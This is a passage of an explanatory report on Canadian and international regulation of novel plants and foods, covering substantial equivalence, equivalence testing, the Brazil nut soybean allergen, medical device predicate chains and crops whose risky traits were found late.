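The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Regulation of plants with novel traits in Canada* describes three stages that a new plant typically passes through, although a developer may enter at any of them. One stage is contained use, in which the plant stays in a laboratory or greenhouse.

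Confined release is a small field trial under conditions meant to keep the plant from spreading. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's (CFIA) *Directive 2000-07* limits each site to one hectare and each submission to five hectares per province. Developers must keep the trial away from crops and wild plants that it could pollinate. If they rely on netting to contain *Brassica rapa*, a relative of canola, and the netting fails, the CFIA imposes an isolation distance of 400 metres. Restrictions on the land continue after harvest, and developers need a plan for recovering plants that escape. Approval takes at least 30 days, because provincial governments have that long to comment. By May 2023, the CFIA (2023) had reviewed more than 2,200 plant lines for such trials.

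Unconfined release allows ordinary farming. Directive 94-08, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Assessment Criteria for Determining Environmental Safety of Plants with Novel Traits* (1994), which the agency last revised in May 2026, sets out what a developer must submit. The developer has to show that the plant is as safe for the Canadian environment as its counterparts, and must describe:

- the plant's identity and origin;
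- the properties of any new gene and of what the gene produces;
- how the plant's observable traits compare with those of a similar plant;
- its known or expected effects on the environment.

The data should be good enough for a peer-reviewed journal. Developers must also submit any other relevant safety data that they have or should reasonably have, so they cannot report only the favourable trials. A complete application includes a plan to watch for unexpected effects after release. For insect-resistant crops, the CFIA typically also wants a plan to delay resistance in the insects, such as planting areas of ordinary crop nearby.

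The CFIA will not begin its review until it has a "biology document" for the species, which gives reviewers an agreed description of the ordinary plant, including how it reproduces and spreads, the toxins it naturally contains and the organisms it interacts with. If none exists, the developer should give the agency a year's notice so that it can have one written.

Food and feed reviews run separately, but the CFIA does not allow anyone to grow a plant that people or livestock might eat until the food and feed reviewers are also ready to approve it. The agency's "no-split approval" policy is meant to keep a crop approved for one use from being used for another. Under the food regulations, Health Canada has 45 days to accept the developer's evidence or ask for more, and then 90 days to assess any further data. If satisfied, it sends a letter saying it has no objection to the sale.

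Approval does not expire, but a developer who learns anything new about the plant's risks to the environment or human health must tell the CFIA immediately. The agency can then change the conditions of release, or cancel the authorisation and order the developer to stop the release.

### A herbicide-tolerant crop made by mutation

Some herbicides kill plants by blocking acetolactate synthase (ALS), an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. Particular mutations in the ALS gene protect the enzyme from these herbicides. Suppose a breeder treats seeds with a mutation-causing chemical, sprays the seedlings with one of these herbicides, and breeds from a survivor that has such a mutation. The EU's GMO law exempts the resulting crop, and the American rules don't cover it.

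In Canada, a breeder needs authorisation for a crop if its trait is new and could harm the environment. A trait is new if no cultivated variety of that species had it before December 1996 and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) has not authorised it since. The crop's herbicide tolerance meets both conditions. It could harm the environment because seed spilled at harvest may grow into weeds that the herbicide no longer kills, pollen may carry the mutation to wild relatives, and repeated spraying favours resistant weeds.

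The application can still be fairly short. ALS genes with these mutations occur in a wide variety of plants, bacteria and fungi, so under Directive 2009-09 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency lets applicants cite published evidence of safe use instead of running extensive toxicity tests on mammals. Since the 2026 revision, the agency has promised to review applications for herbicide-tolerant plants without foreign DNA within 60 days if a biology document exists.

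Several approved crops have ALS mutations of this kind. By 2023 the CFIA had assessed more than 90 herbicide-tolerant plants of all types. Breeders had developed more than 25 of them by conventional methods, which the agency takes to include mutagenesis. *Advancements in genomic crop techniques and considerations for regulation and food safety* mentions others that arose through somaclonal variation, which is mutation in plants regrown from cultured cells. A rule that applied only to genetic engineering would have missed plants developed in these ways.

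The review mainly adds control over how farmers use the crop. In 2023 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) explained that it authorises herbicide-tolerant plants on condition that the developer has a management plan, covering matters such as crop rotation and monitoring for resistant weeds. The general rule in the 2026 directive seems looser, because developers do not routinely have to submit the plan for assessment. The CFIA may ask for it if the plant is weedier than usual or could pass its genes to troublesome weeds.

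### The guidance of 2022 and 2023

The regulations define a novel food broadly. They include food from any plant that someone has intentionally modified so that it shows a characteristic not seen in it before, loses an old one, or goes outside the expected range. Read literally, this could cover many conventionally bred varieties. In 2022 Health Canada adopted a narrower reading, which it added to Health Canada's *Guidelines for the Safety Assessment of Novel Foods* (2006). A food from a new plant variety is not novel if the genetic modification meets all five of these conditions:

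1. It does not alter one of the plant's own proteins in a way that creates or increases similarity to a known allergen or toxin relevant to human health.
2. It does not raise a known allergen, toxin or anti-nutrient (a substance that interferes with nutrition) above the range documented for the species.
3. It has no impact on key nutrients or on how the body uses them.
4. It does not intentionally change how people use the plant as food.
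5. It leaves no foreign DNA in the final plant.

Two proteins count as significantly similar if more than 35% of their overall sequences match or if they share a run of eight identical amino acids. DNA counts as foreign if it comes from outside the species and conventional breeding could not have introduced it. If a breeder edits a plant with CRISPR and the DNA for the editing tool remains in the plant, that DNA is foreign.

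The CFIA followed in May 2023 with new guidance on seeds. A crop plant always needs authorisation if it contains foreign DNA or has a new, commercially useful herbicide tolerance. For other traits, breeders apply the five environmental criteria themselves. The guidance covers only familiar cultivated species, and the CFIA advised anyone working on forest trees or new crops to contact the agency.

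Under both sets of guidance, gene editing alone does not make a plant novel. The CFIA reasoned that editing can produce the same genetic result as conventional breeding, usually with fewer unintended changes. An edited plant still needs review if its trait requires it. Canada approved a gene-edited, herbicide-tolerant canola years before the new guidance, in 2014 according to *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* or in 2017 according to *Genome Edited Crops Touch the Market*.

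The rule on foreign DNA is hard to reconcile with the rest of the system. The CFIA cites experience to justify it, stating that plants with foreign DNA are not equivalent to conventional ones. But Health Canada relies on a 2015 review by Canadian regulators, which concluded that the unintended changes caused by inserting DNA are no different from those that occur in ordinary breeding. If the review is right, the danger depends on what the inserted gene does, and the only reason to review a plant with a harmless foreign gene is the gene's origin. The rule is easy to apply and catches plants with functions that breeders could not have added, but it works much like a process trigger.

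### Repeating a change that regulators have already reviewed

Canada has a shorter regulatory path for "retransformants", plants that developers modify with a genetic change already assessed in another plant. This path is the closest thing in crop law to a rule for updates. The two regulators set different conditions for using it.

For environmental release, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency distinguishes retransformation from remutation. In retransformation, the developer inserts a construct (an assembled piece of DNA) identical to the one in an authorised plant of the same species. In remutation, the new plant has the same mutation as an authorised plant of the same species. In both cases the change must produce the same novel trait, and the new plant must meet three further conditions:

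- The trait is expressed within a similar range to that of the authorised plant.
- The developer knows, from having characterised the plant, that it has no additional novel traits and is substantially equivalent to the original in its specific use and in its safety for the environment and for human and animal health.
- The plant satisfies any food and feed requirements that apply.

The original authorisation then covers a remutated plant, under the same conditions. For a retransformed plant, the developer must notify the CFIA and supply a unique identifier. The agency can ask for the supporting data in either case.

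Health Canada has a shorter review for retransformants but does not exempt them. The inserted DNA sequence must be identical to that of a previously assessed genetically modified plant. The resulting changes to the genome need not be identical, but they must produce the same characteristic through the same mechanism of action. The developer must submit:

- a description showing that the plant meets this definition;
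- a complete molecular characterisation, with data or reasoning to show that the characteristic and its mechanism are the same;
- a scientific rationale for treating the nutritional composition as equivalent;
- a scientific rationale for applying the earlier evidence on toxicity and allergies;
- a chemical analysis, if the trait intentionally changes the plant's uptake of chemicals;
- an explanation of any difference in how much of the food people are likely to eat, where this applies.

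Health Canada aims to finish its review within 120 days of receiving a complete submission, compared with 410 days for a novel food unlike any it has assessed. It may add 45 days if it needs clarification, and nobody may sell the food before receiving written confirmation. Health Canada's *Proposed new guidance pieces for the Novel Foods Regulation* would have limited the path to characteristics the department had assessed more than once, but the final definition requires only one previously assessed plant.

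A developer may argue that the plant's nutritional composition is equivalent without measuring it again. This is the weak point, because an identical piece of DNA can land in a different place and disrupt a different gene. Health Canada answers that developers produce thousands of plants with the same insert, discard those with visible problems, and breed the chosen one for several generations. This process makes a serious fault less likely, but it depends on the developer having looked for the right problems.

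Retransformation also repeats a known change, whereas a model update usually adds a new one. The CFIA's rule for stacks, plants that combine several authorised traits, is closer to the case of a model update. Developers must give 60 days' notice before releasing a stack. The agency may ask for data, and may require a full assessment if the traits need incompatible management, might interact harmfully, or would allow the crop to be grown in a new part of the country. The rule addresses the risk that changes which are safe separately may not be safe together, which was the problem with OpenAI's GPT‑4o update in April 2025.

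### The approval record

Published totals differ because sources count different things. Health Canada had assessed foods from more than 140 genetically modified varieties by 2022, and the CFIA had authorised more than 120 plants for release by 2023. Lubieniechi and colleagues give a total of 147 since 1995, which they describe as approved genetically engineered varieties in one passage and as applications for plants with novel traits in another. The second description is probably accurate, since the CFIA's decisions include many conventionally bred plants.

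The review periods of 60, 120 and 410 days are targets, so they do not show how long developers wait. The cost of regulatory approval is also unclear. Lubieniechi and colleagues write that it has come to exceed $100 million, but they cite a report published by the industry association CropLife, and the figure is not specific to Canada.

In their breakdown by developer, multinational companies submitted 89% of the 147 Canadian applications, small and medium-sized firms submitted 15, and public breeders submitted one. Lubieniechi and colleagues praise Canada's product-based system and blame process triggers for driving smaller developers out. But in Argentina, where the use of modern biotechnology triggers review, foreign multinationals account for 90% of approvals. This suggests that the cost of review matters more to small developers than what triggers it. The comparison is not conclusive,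 because exporters must also satisfy other countries' regulators.

Health Canada reports that it found all of the 140 or more varieties safe to eat. This figure counts the agency's own decisions before sale, so it would not reflect a mistake discovered later. Lubieniechi and colleagues report that regulators around the world have carried out 4,485 risk assessments since 1992, all of which concluded that commercial engineered crops pose no different risks from comparable conventional ones. A study by the US National Academies likewise found no substantiated evidence of a difference in health risks.

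### The dispute over self-assessment

The Canadian Biotechnology Action Network's *Comments submitted to Health Canada* (2021) opposed the food guidance when it was still a proposal. The network, a coalition of 16 farming, environmental and social justice groups, sees a conflict of interest when developers decide whether the rules apply to their own products, and calls the result "corporate self-regulation". It wants the government to review every gene-edited food. The National Farmers Union, a member of the network, objected in its *Submission to Health Canada on Proposed New Guidance for Novel Food Regulations* that the department was narrowing the meaning of "novel" without changing the regulation.

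The union is right about the method, and Health Canada itself describes its interpretation as narrow. The network's broader charge is partly justified. Seed developers had been deciding for themselves whether their plants were novel since at least 2009, but the guidance gave them firmer grounds for deciding that an edited plant was not novel. In its summary, the network also argues from the possible side effects of editing and does not cite a Canadian product that harmed anyone. Its proposal would also introduce a process trigger for gene editing, which is open to McHughen's objections.

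The favourable safety record, however, covers plants that regulators examined. It is little evidence about plants that developers clear themselves, so it does not resolve the network's objection. For those plants, the agencies rely on breeders' habits. The CFIA notes that a breeding programme commonly starts with 8,000 to 12,000 plants and ends with two to four. Breeders have good commercial reasons to discard a plant that yields poorly or tastes bad, but less reason to search for a subtle effect on wild relatives or on a minor nutrient.

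Outsiders also have limited means of checking. Developers can choose whether to ask Health Canada to list their non-novel gene-edited plants, whereas the EU requires category 1 plants to be listed in its database. Before listing a plant, officials consider whether they agree that it is not novel. The transparency page of Health Canada's *Novel foods* describes this decision as "not a safety assessment". Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Chair's Report to the Minister on the Industry-Government Technical Committee* notes that organic growers were concerned about the CFIA's guidance because they worried about keeping track of edited seed.

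To learn how often developers misjudge their own plants, officials would have to test a sample of the plants they declared not novel. But the extra monitoring that the CFIA announced in 2023 was a routine scan of public and subscription information sources, which is more likely to find plants that developers have advertised than plants nobody has mentioned.

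## What does "substantial equivalence" mean, and how well has it worked?

Substantial equivalence is the principle that regulators can assess a new food by comparing it with a familiar one and studying the differences. Canada's Seeds Regulations use the phrase to define a novel trait, but food regulators adopted it to solve a practical problem. Toxicologists usually test a chemical by feeding it to animals in doses far above what a person would consume. They cannot do this with a whole food such as maize, because a rat cannot eat a thousand times a human portion, and an unbalanced diet may make the animal ill even if the maize is harmless. Many ordinary foods would also do badly in such tests, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Codex Principles and Guidelines on Foods Derived from Biotechnology* (2003), which set the international standard for assessing genetically modified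 (GM) foods. Potatoes, for example, contain the natural toxin solanine. People accept potatoes because of long experience with them, and regulators use that experience as the standard for new foods.

### The OECD's principle and the procedure built on it

The principle of substantial equivalence comes from *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology*, published in 1993 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. Its main conclusion was that a food found to be substantially equivalent to an existing one "can be treated in the same manner with respect to safety". If equivalence was hard to establish, evaluators should concentrate on the differences.

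One of the OECD's examples was a potato engineered to make the coat protein of a plant virus. Viruses often infect ordinary potatoes, so people have long eaten these proteins without harm. The new potato would count as equivalent if it contained roughly as much of the protein as an infected potato and evaluators had also considered its natural toxins, its starch and how much of it people eat. But a protein that is safe in one food may not be safe in another. Cowpeas contain a protein that interferes with digestion until cooking destroys it. If a developer moved its gene into another plant, evaluators would have to ask whether people cook that plant thoroughly enough to destroy the protein.

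By 2003 the Codex Alimentarius Commission had developed the principle into a detailed procedure for GM plants:

1. The developer chooses a comparator, ideally the parent line, which has almost the same genes apart from the inserted DNA. The comparator must be a conventional plant that people have experience of eating safely.
2. The developer describes the inserted DNA, where it landed and what it produces, and shows that the trait is stable over several generations.
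3. The developer grows both plants under the same conditions at a range of sites, compares their growth, and measures important nutrients, natural toxins and substances that interfere with nutrition.
4. Toxicologists study the differences. If the plant makes a new protein, they compare its sequence with those of known toxins and check whether heat and digestion break it down. They may also feed it to animals if people have never safely eaten anything similar.
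5. Assessors judge whether the new protein could cause allergies. They combine several kinds of evidence because no single test predicts this well enough.

A new food can differ from the old one and still be approved. Assessors consider whether the difference goes beyond the crop's natural variation and whether it matters to health. They then decide whether the new food is as safe as the old one. Concluding that it is as safe is a weaker claim than saying that it is safe.

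### From a verdict to a starting point

The OECD's conclusion could easily be read to mean that once a food was found equivalent, its assessment was over. European law applied it this way. *Recasting "Substantial Equivalence"* (Levidow, Murphy and Carr, 2007) describes how the EU's 1997 regulation on novel foods gave a simplified procedure to any food substantially equivalent to an existing one. Such a food needed no risk assessment, and several GM foods reached the market this way in the late 1990s. The United States did not require approval. Companies usually sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data on a food's composition, and the agency replied with a letter noting the company's own conclusion that the food was safe.

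In 1998 the British government's advisers on novel foods decided that the European route was suitable only for fully processed foods that no longer contained intact DNA or protein, and EU guidelines adopted similar limits. In June 1999, after protests and a series of food scandals, EU environment ministers in effect stopped approving new GM products.

The United Nations' food and health agencies then asked 27 experts to review the principle. FAO/WHO's *Safety aspects of genetically modified foods of plant origin* (2000) defended it as the best method available, but described it as a way to structure a safety assessment. The experts attributed some of the criticism to the "mistaken perception" that equivalence was the end of the assessment. This was too generous to the regulators, because equivalence did end the assessment under the EU's simplified procedure. In 2003 the Codex Alimentarius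 Commission adopted the experts' position and called equivalence the "starting point" of an assessment.

That year, Regulation 1829/2003 ended the EU's simplified procedure for GM foods. Its preamble gives the same reason as the Codex guidelines, that equivalence is a key step in a safety assessment but is not a safety assessment in itself. It also cites the need for a clear, uniform authorisation system. Levidow and colleagues think there was a political reason too, that governments wanted to restore public confidence without giving up a concept they had committed to. Since then, even oil refined from a GM crop has needed full authorisation. The 2026 rules on gene-edited plants will exempt category 1 plants, whose equivalence officials judge by counting changes to the DNA.

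### The argument in *Nature*

The best-known attack on the principle appeared in *Nature* in October 1999. Erik Millstone, a science policy researcher, and his co-authors Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer called substantial equivalence "pseudo-scientific", a commercial and political judgement presented as science. They argued that nobody had defined how different a food must be before it stopped being equivalent, and that scientists could not predict a food's toxicity from its chemical composition. According to edie, they drew a comparison with wine grapes, whose chemistry people have studied for centuries without learning how the genes produce the flavour. They also argued that the principle discouraged research, because a company that had shown chemical similarity had no reason to look further. They wanted biological, toxicological and immunological tests.

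Several scientists replied within days. Anthony Trewavas and Christopher Leaver, both professors of plant science, pointed out that the argument applied equally to every conventionally bred variety, since each might react differently to every herbicide, pest and soil. "We would be drowning in toxicity tests", they wrote in a letter quoted by Radford (1999). This is a good objection to the proposed remedy, especially as animal tests on whole foods are so insensitive, but it does not answer the point that composition is a poor guide to toxicity.

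Others defended the principle in modest terms, but they described it differently. Peter Kearns of the OECD and Paul Mayers of Health Canada wrote that it was no substitute for a safety assessment, and that any differences could lead to nutritional, toxicological and immunological tests. Miller (1999), a former FDA official who had belonged to the OECD's expert group, called it regulatory shorthand for foods that do not need special, case-by-case scrutiny. Miller's reading makes equivalence a reason not to investigate, which is what Millstone and his co-authors had complained about.

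Porter (1999) reports in *Need for Testing of Bioengineered Foods Debated* that Steve Taylor, who chaired an international panel on the safety of these foods, insisted that developers ran extensive toxicological tests on each one. They may have done so, but American law did not require it.

Millstone's group also suspected that spraying a herbicide-tolerant soybean might change its composition, and complained that Monsanto, its developer, had done too little testing. Derek Burke, who had chaired the British advisory committee, called the idea that the gene and the herbicide together could make the plant poisonous "bizarre". Yet under the 2003 Codex guidelines, assessors may need to compare the crop as farmers will grow it, for example after herbicide spraying. Nobody had shown that sprayed soybeans were toxic, but the critics were right that a comparison should reflect how farmers use the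 crop.

Burke added that 300 million Americans had eaten GM food for four years without any sign of a problem. This is good evidence against severe, immediate poisoning, but it provides little evidence about slower or more common illnesses. The FAO/WHO experts noted that population studies would be unlikely to distinguish such effects from the harm that ordinary diets already do.

In Canada, an expert panel of the Royal Society, which the government had asked for advice, made a similar criticism in *Elements of precaution* (Barrett, Beare-Rogers and colleagues, 2001). The panel distinguished two uses of "substantial equivalence". As a safety standard, it means that tests have shown a new food to be no riskier than its counterpart, while as a decision threshold, it means that regulators assume this because the two are broadly similar, and therefore ask for fewer tests. The panel accepted the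 safety standard but wanted rigorous testing to replace the threshold. The report led to accusations of political bias, according to Research Money's *Royal Society of Canada report on GM food regulation sparks allegations*. The Government of Canada responded with an action plan, in which it acknowledged a need to keep improving the system.

Health Canada has since told critics that equivalence "serves only as a starting point for the safety assessment". That is a fair description of food reviews. But for traits that developers clear themselves under the Seeds Regulations, substantial equivalence is still a decision threshold.

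### Differences that nobody measures

The most serious weakness of any comparison is that it can reveal only differences in what someone measures. The FAO/WHO experts gave two examples, both in rice. Developers had altered one rice to contain less glutelin, a protein that is undesirable in brewing sake. The plants also made more prolamins, another group of proteins, to an extent that might have affected nutrition or allergies if people had eaten the rice. Standard measurements of total protein and amino acids would not have revealed the change, which scientists found only when they separated the proteins on a gel. The other example was "golden rice", engineered to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. It unexpectedly accumulated related pigments called xanthophylls, which a routine nutritional analysis would also have missed.

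Neither change was known to be harmful. Greenpeace, which opposed GM crops altogether, drew a more alarming comparison with mad cow disease. It argued that chemical analysis of the sheep offal in cattle feed would not have detected the infectious protein that causes scrapie, a related disease of sheep. The example shows that two foods can match on a long list of nutrients and still differ in safety, though it does not suggest that GM crops carry a similar hazard.

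One possible remedy is profiling, in which a laboratory measures large numbers of genes, proteins or small molecules without deciding in advance which are important. In 2000 the FAO/WHO experts considered it promising but not yet reliable. Mesnage and colleagues later profiled NK603, an approved herbicide-tolerant maize. They found that its proteins and the products of its metabolism differed from those of its comparator, and concluded that the two were not substantially equivalent. Health Canada reconsidered its earlier assessment in response to the study, and repeated that a difference calls for more information but does not by itself show a risk to consumers.

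Profiling makes regulators less likely to miss a change, but it also finds many more differences, since no two varieties are identical in every molecule. Regulators then need a way to decide which differences are large enough to matter.

### Testing for equivalence

The usual statistical test in crop trials is poorly suited to this task. It checks whether the measured difference between two plants is larger than chance would be likely to produce. If it is not, researchers report "no significant difference", and readers may take this to mean that the plants are the same. But a small or careless trial produces imprecise measurements, which can hide a large difference, so a developer that wanted to find no difference would benefit from running a poor trial. ANSES, the French food safety agency, examined 17 articles on feeding GM crops to rats and found that the researchers had used tests of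 this kind without considering how likely they were to detect a real difference.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It begins by assuming that the two plants differ by an unacceptable amount, and the data must rule this out. Suppose that *d* is the measured difference, *s* is its standard error (a measure of how imprecise *d* is), and *L* is the largest difference that regulators will accept. The plants pass if both of these statements are true:

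*d* − *t* × *s* > −*L*  and  *d* + *t* × *s* < *L*

The multiplier *t* comes from statistical tables and is about 1.7 for a moderately large trial. The plant passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference, from *d* − *t* × *s* to *d* + *t* × *s*, lies inside the limits. A plant whose true difference is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose the limit is 20% and two trials each measure a difference of 5%. One trial is precise, with an interval from −2% to 12%, so the plant passes. The other is imprecise, with an interval from −15% to 25%, so the plant fails. Under the usual test, neither difference would be significant, because both intervals include zero.

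Regulators still have to choose *L*. For generic medicines, they commonly require measures of absorption to be within a factor of 1.25 of the original's. Crops have no agreed figure. Some early studies used 20% for every substance, although the amount of a vitamin may vary much more between varieties than the amount of starch.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses GM crops for the EU, derives the limits from this natural variation. It has combined tests of difference and equivalence since 2011, according to Van Der Voet and Paoletti, in *Equivalence Testing Approaches in Genetically Modified Organism Risk Assessment*. van der Voet, Perry and colleagues (2011), in *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, explain the method. The developer grows the GM crop, its conventional counterpart and several commercial varieties, called reference varieties, in the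 same trial. The counterpart shows what the genetic change has altered, and the reference varieties show how much ordinary crops differ from one another. For each substance, the target is the range that would contain the middle 95% of such varieties. Because a trial includes only a few of them, the calculation widens the range to allow for uncertainty. On a logarithmic scale, the limits are:

*m* ± *t* × *s*ᵣ

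Here *m* is the average of the reference varieties, *s*ᵣ is a standard error that includes the variation between them, and *t* is slightly more than 2.

van der Voet and colleagues applied the method to a trial of GM maize in which laboratories had measured 53 characteristics. The maize differed significantly from its counterpart in 23 of them, when chance alone would have produced about five. Most of the differences were small. The equivalence calculation broke down for two characteristics because the trial detected no variation among the reference varieties. Of the other 51, 44 passed, five were probably equivalent but did not pass the strict test, and two fell outside the limits.

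Individual results show why both tests are useful. The amino acid glycine was 3.5% higher in the GM maize than in its counterpart, a statistically significant difference, but well within the range of ordinary maize. Palmitic acid was above that range in both the GM maize and the counterpart, so the genetic change was probably not the cause. Niacin, a B vitamin, most needed further study. It was 13% lower in the GM maize than in the counterpart and 24% lower than the average of the reference varieties, which put it just outside the limits.

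The method provides the definition of equivalence that critics said was missing, but its limits describe what is normal rather than what is safe, as van der Voet and colleagues acknowledge. If a nutrient varies widely among commercial varieties, a new crop with much less of it can still pass. Choosing more varied reference varieties will widen the limits. EFSA describes its calculation as an approximation because it treats limits estimated from a few varieties as exact. The tests also assess one characteristic at a time, and EFSA (2009) wrote that judging many together would require further research.

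### The soybean with a Brazil nut protein

Soybeans contain little methionine, an amino acid that people and animals need in their diet. In the early 1990s Pioneer Hi-Bred, an American seed company, tried to raise the amount by adding a Brazil nut gene for 2S albumin, a protein rich in methionine. Brazil nuts were known to cause allergies, but nobody had established whether this protein was responsible. Pioneer paid researchers at the University of Nebraska to find out.

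Nordlee, Taylor and colleagues (1996), in *Identification of a Brazil-nut allergen in transgenic soybeans*, used blood serum from people with Brazil nut allergy. Their serum contains IgE antibodies, which attach to the proteins that cause the allergic reaction. The study had three parts:

- With serum from four people, the researchers measured whether extracts of the engineered soybean competed with Brazil nut proteins for these antibodies. The extracts did so.
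- With serum from nine people, they separated the proteins on a gel to see which ones the antibodies attached to. Antibodies from eight of the nine attached to 2S albumin, both in its purified form and in the engineered soybean.
- They pricked the skin of three people with small amounts of each extract. All three reacted to the Brazil nut and to the engineered soybean, but not to the ordinary soybean.

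The researchers concluded that 2S albumin was probably a major Brazil nut allergen and that genetic engineering had transferred it into the soybean. Pioneer ended the project long before the soybeans could reach the market, according to TIEE, a collection of ecology teaching materials.

This case is better evidence for the comparative method than a long list of approvals, because the product contained a real hazard and the tests found it. The comparison with ordinary soybeans was essential because it showed that the reaction came from the new protein. But measuring nutrients would have shown the extra methionine that Pioneer wanted and missed the allergen. The researchers found it because they knew the gene came from an allergenic food and could obtain blood from people with that allergy.

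Neither advantage exists for a protein that people have never eaten. The Royal Society of Canada's panel likewise judged allergy tests accurate when the gene came from a known allergenic source, but indirect and nonspecific when the protein was unfamiliar. Regulators must then rely on clues such as resemblance to known allergens.

A positive result in nine people was convincing, but a negative result would have been much less so. If only one in five people with Brazil nut allergy reacted to this protein, there would have been about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that none of nine randomly chosen patients did. The Codex guidelines therefore advise against moving genes from commonly allergenic foods unless the developer has documented that the gene does not produce an allergen.

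### Chains of comparison in device law

According to Miller, the OECD took the phrase "substantial equivalence" from American medical device law at the suggestion of a White House adviser. The concept has led to a problem in device law that food regulators have mostly avoided.

A company that wants to sell a moderately risky medical device in the United States can usually use a procedure called 510(k). The company shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, which is a device already cleared for sale. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to devices on sale before the modern law took effect in 1976. There may have been no clinical trial at any point in the chain.

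In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg examined one such chain in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that of a metal-on-metal hip implant, in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket. The Gray Sheet's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* identifies it as DePuy's ASR hip system, which the company had recalled. Its ancestry included 95 different devices. In a passage reproduced in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018), Ardaugh and colleagues write that many predicates have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons have stopped using some because of poor results.

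Small differences can accumulate in such a chain. If each device may differ from its predicate by up to *L*, the device after *n* steps may differ from the original by up to *n* × *L*, and percentage differences grow faster because they compound. For example, if each new implant could wear out 5% faster than the last and still count as equivalent, the implant after ten steps could wear out 63% faster than the first (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The 510(k) procedure sets no such percentage, but any system that lets each cleared product become the next comparator permits this drift. The choice of comparator therefore also matters in the EU's test for "similarly safe" AI models.

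A chain can also branch, because companies have been able to claim equivalence to parts of several earlier devices. A new hip might combine a socket resembling one predicate with a ball resembling another, even if nobody had tested the two together.

*Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal hips, most of them between 2003 and 2010. The implants failed more often than those made of other materials, and nearly half of one type had failed within six years. The ancestry of the ASR shows that the FDA could clear an implant without anyone having tested it, or its ancestors, in patients. It does not prove that the chain of predicates caused these failures, since a device with a single, well-tested predicate can also fail. Even a stricter procedure might not have been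 enough. Rita Redberg, one of the study's authors, told UCSF (2013) that even premarket approval, the FDA's more demanding route, does not always involve randomised trials.

Food regulators prevent most chains of this kind by restricting the choice of comparator. During the Codex negotiations, the United States proposed letting one GM food serve as the conventional counterpart for another, but the other governments did not accept this. Under the guidelines, GM foods will not serve as conventional counterparts "for the foreseeable future". A developer that modifies a GM maize for the fifth time must therefore compare it with a conventional maize. Canada's shorter path for retransformants allows comparison with an engineered plant, but the inserted DNA must be identical, so that DNA cannot drift from one plant to the next.

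## What happened when an organism's unexpected traits were found late?

Breeders and genetic engineers have sometimes learned of an important trait only after they had passed the organism on to others. The five cases below involve two conventionally bred crops, two engineered crops and a gene-edited bull. In some, the law required no review. In others, the developer skipped a test, a crop spread beyond its limits, or regulators misjudged how people would use the product.

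### Conventional crops that nobody had to review

All potatoes contain glycoalkaloids, natural toxins such as solanine that help the plant resist insects. *Genetic and Environmental Control of Potato Glycoalkaloids*, a review of the research, cites a suggested safe limit of 20–25 milligrams per 100 grams and reports illnesses from potatoes containing 40 milligrams per 100 grams. A breeder in Pennsylvania developed the Lenape potato in 1967 by ordinary crossing, and it had about twice the usual amount of glycoalkaloids. American law did not require anyone to review it.

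The Lenape potato's high glycoalkaloid content was discovered by accident in 1969, when one of two Canadians who had been eating Lenapes fell ill, according to CooksInfo's *Lenape potatoes*. Some people resisted a withdrawal, but USDA and Pennsylvania's agricultural research station withdrew the variety in February 1970, about three years after its release. NPGS, the American national seed and plant collection, still keeps it as a standard for high glycoalkaloid content.

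Scientists already knew about these toxins, and a chemical test would have revealed the excess. Health Canada's current guidance would probably make Lenape a novel food because of its toxins, but the breeder would still have to measure them. The triggers in USDA's rules and the EU's GMO law depend on how an organism was made, so they would not cover a conventionally bred potato like Lenape even today.

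The second conventional crop caused far more damage. To make hybrid maize seed, companies cross two inbred lines and must stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which produce the pollen. Breeders then found an easier method using Texas cytoplasm, a type of cell material that plants inherit from their mothers. Plants that have it can't make fertile pollen. By 1970 it was in 85% of American maize by area, according to PlantwisePlus Knowledge Bank's *Cochliobolus heterostrophus (southern leaf spot)*.

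Maize with Texas cytoplasm turned out to be extremely vulnerable to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* explains that the blight had seldom done serious damage in the United States until 1969. In 1970 it destroyed 15% of the crop, at a cost of $1 billion, according to Bruns's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (2017). *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) gives a loss of about 16%, or $8 billion in current terms, and AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* puts it at 25%.

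There had been warnings. Bruns reports that scientists had identified the new race in the Philippines in 1961, eight years before it appeared in the main American maize region. In Wisconsin, plant pathologists noticed that the mother plants in their crossing fields were badly blighted while the male plants were almost healthy. They grew pairs of inbred lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. University of Wisconsin's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes this experiment, on a different fungal disease, as the first sign of what was coming. The comparator was well chosen, but by then most of the country's seed had the same weakness.

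Seed companies went back to other types of cytoplasm and to removing tassels by hand. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that the replacement hybrids performed worse but resisted the disease. The epidemic lasted only one year.

A safety review of the individual plants might not have prevented this, since they grew well until the new fungus arrived. Their shared weakness became a national problem because nearly every farmer was growing them. Neither Canada's definition of a novel trait nor the EU's Annex I accounts for how widely farmers will plant crops with the trait.

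### A test that the developer did not run

Recombinetics, a company in Minnesota, began developing hornless dairy cattle in 2013. Some cattle naturally have a gene variant that prevents horns from growing, and the company used gene editing to copy it into the DNA of dairy cattle. It delivered the variant in a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA that should have disappeared once the edit was complete.

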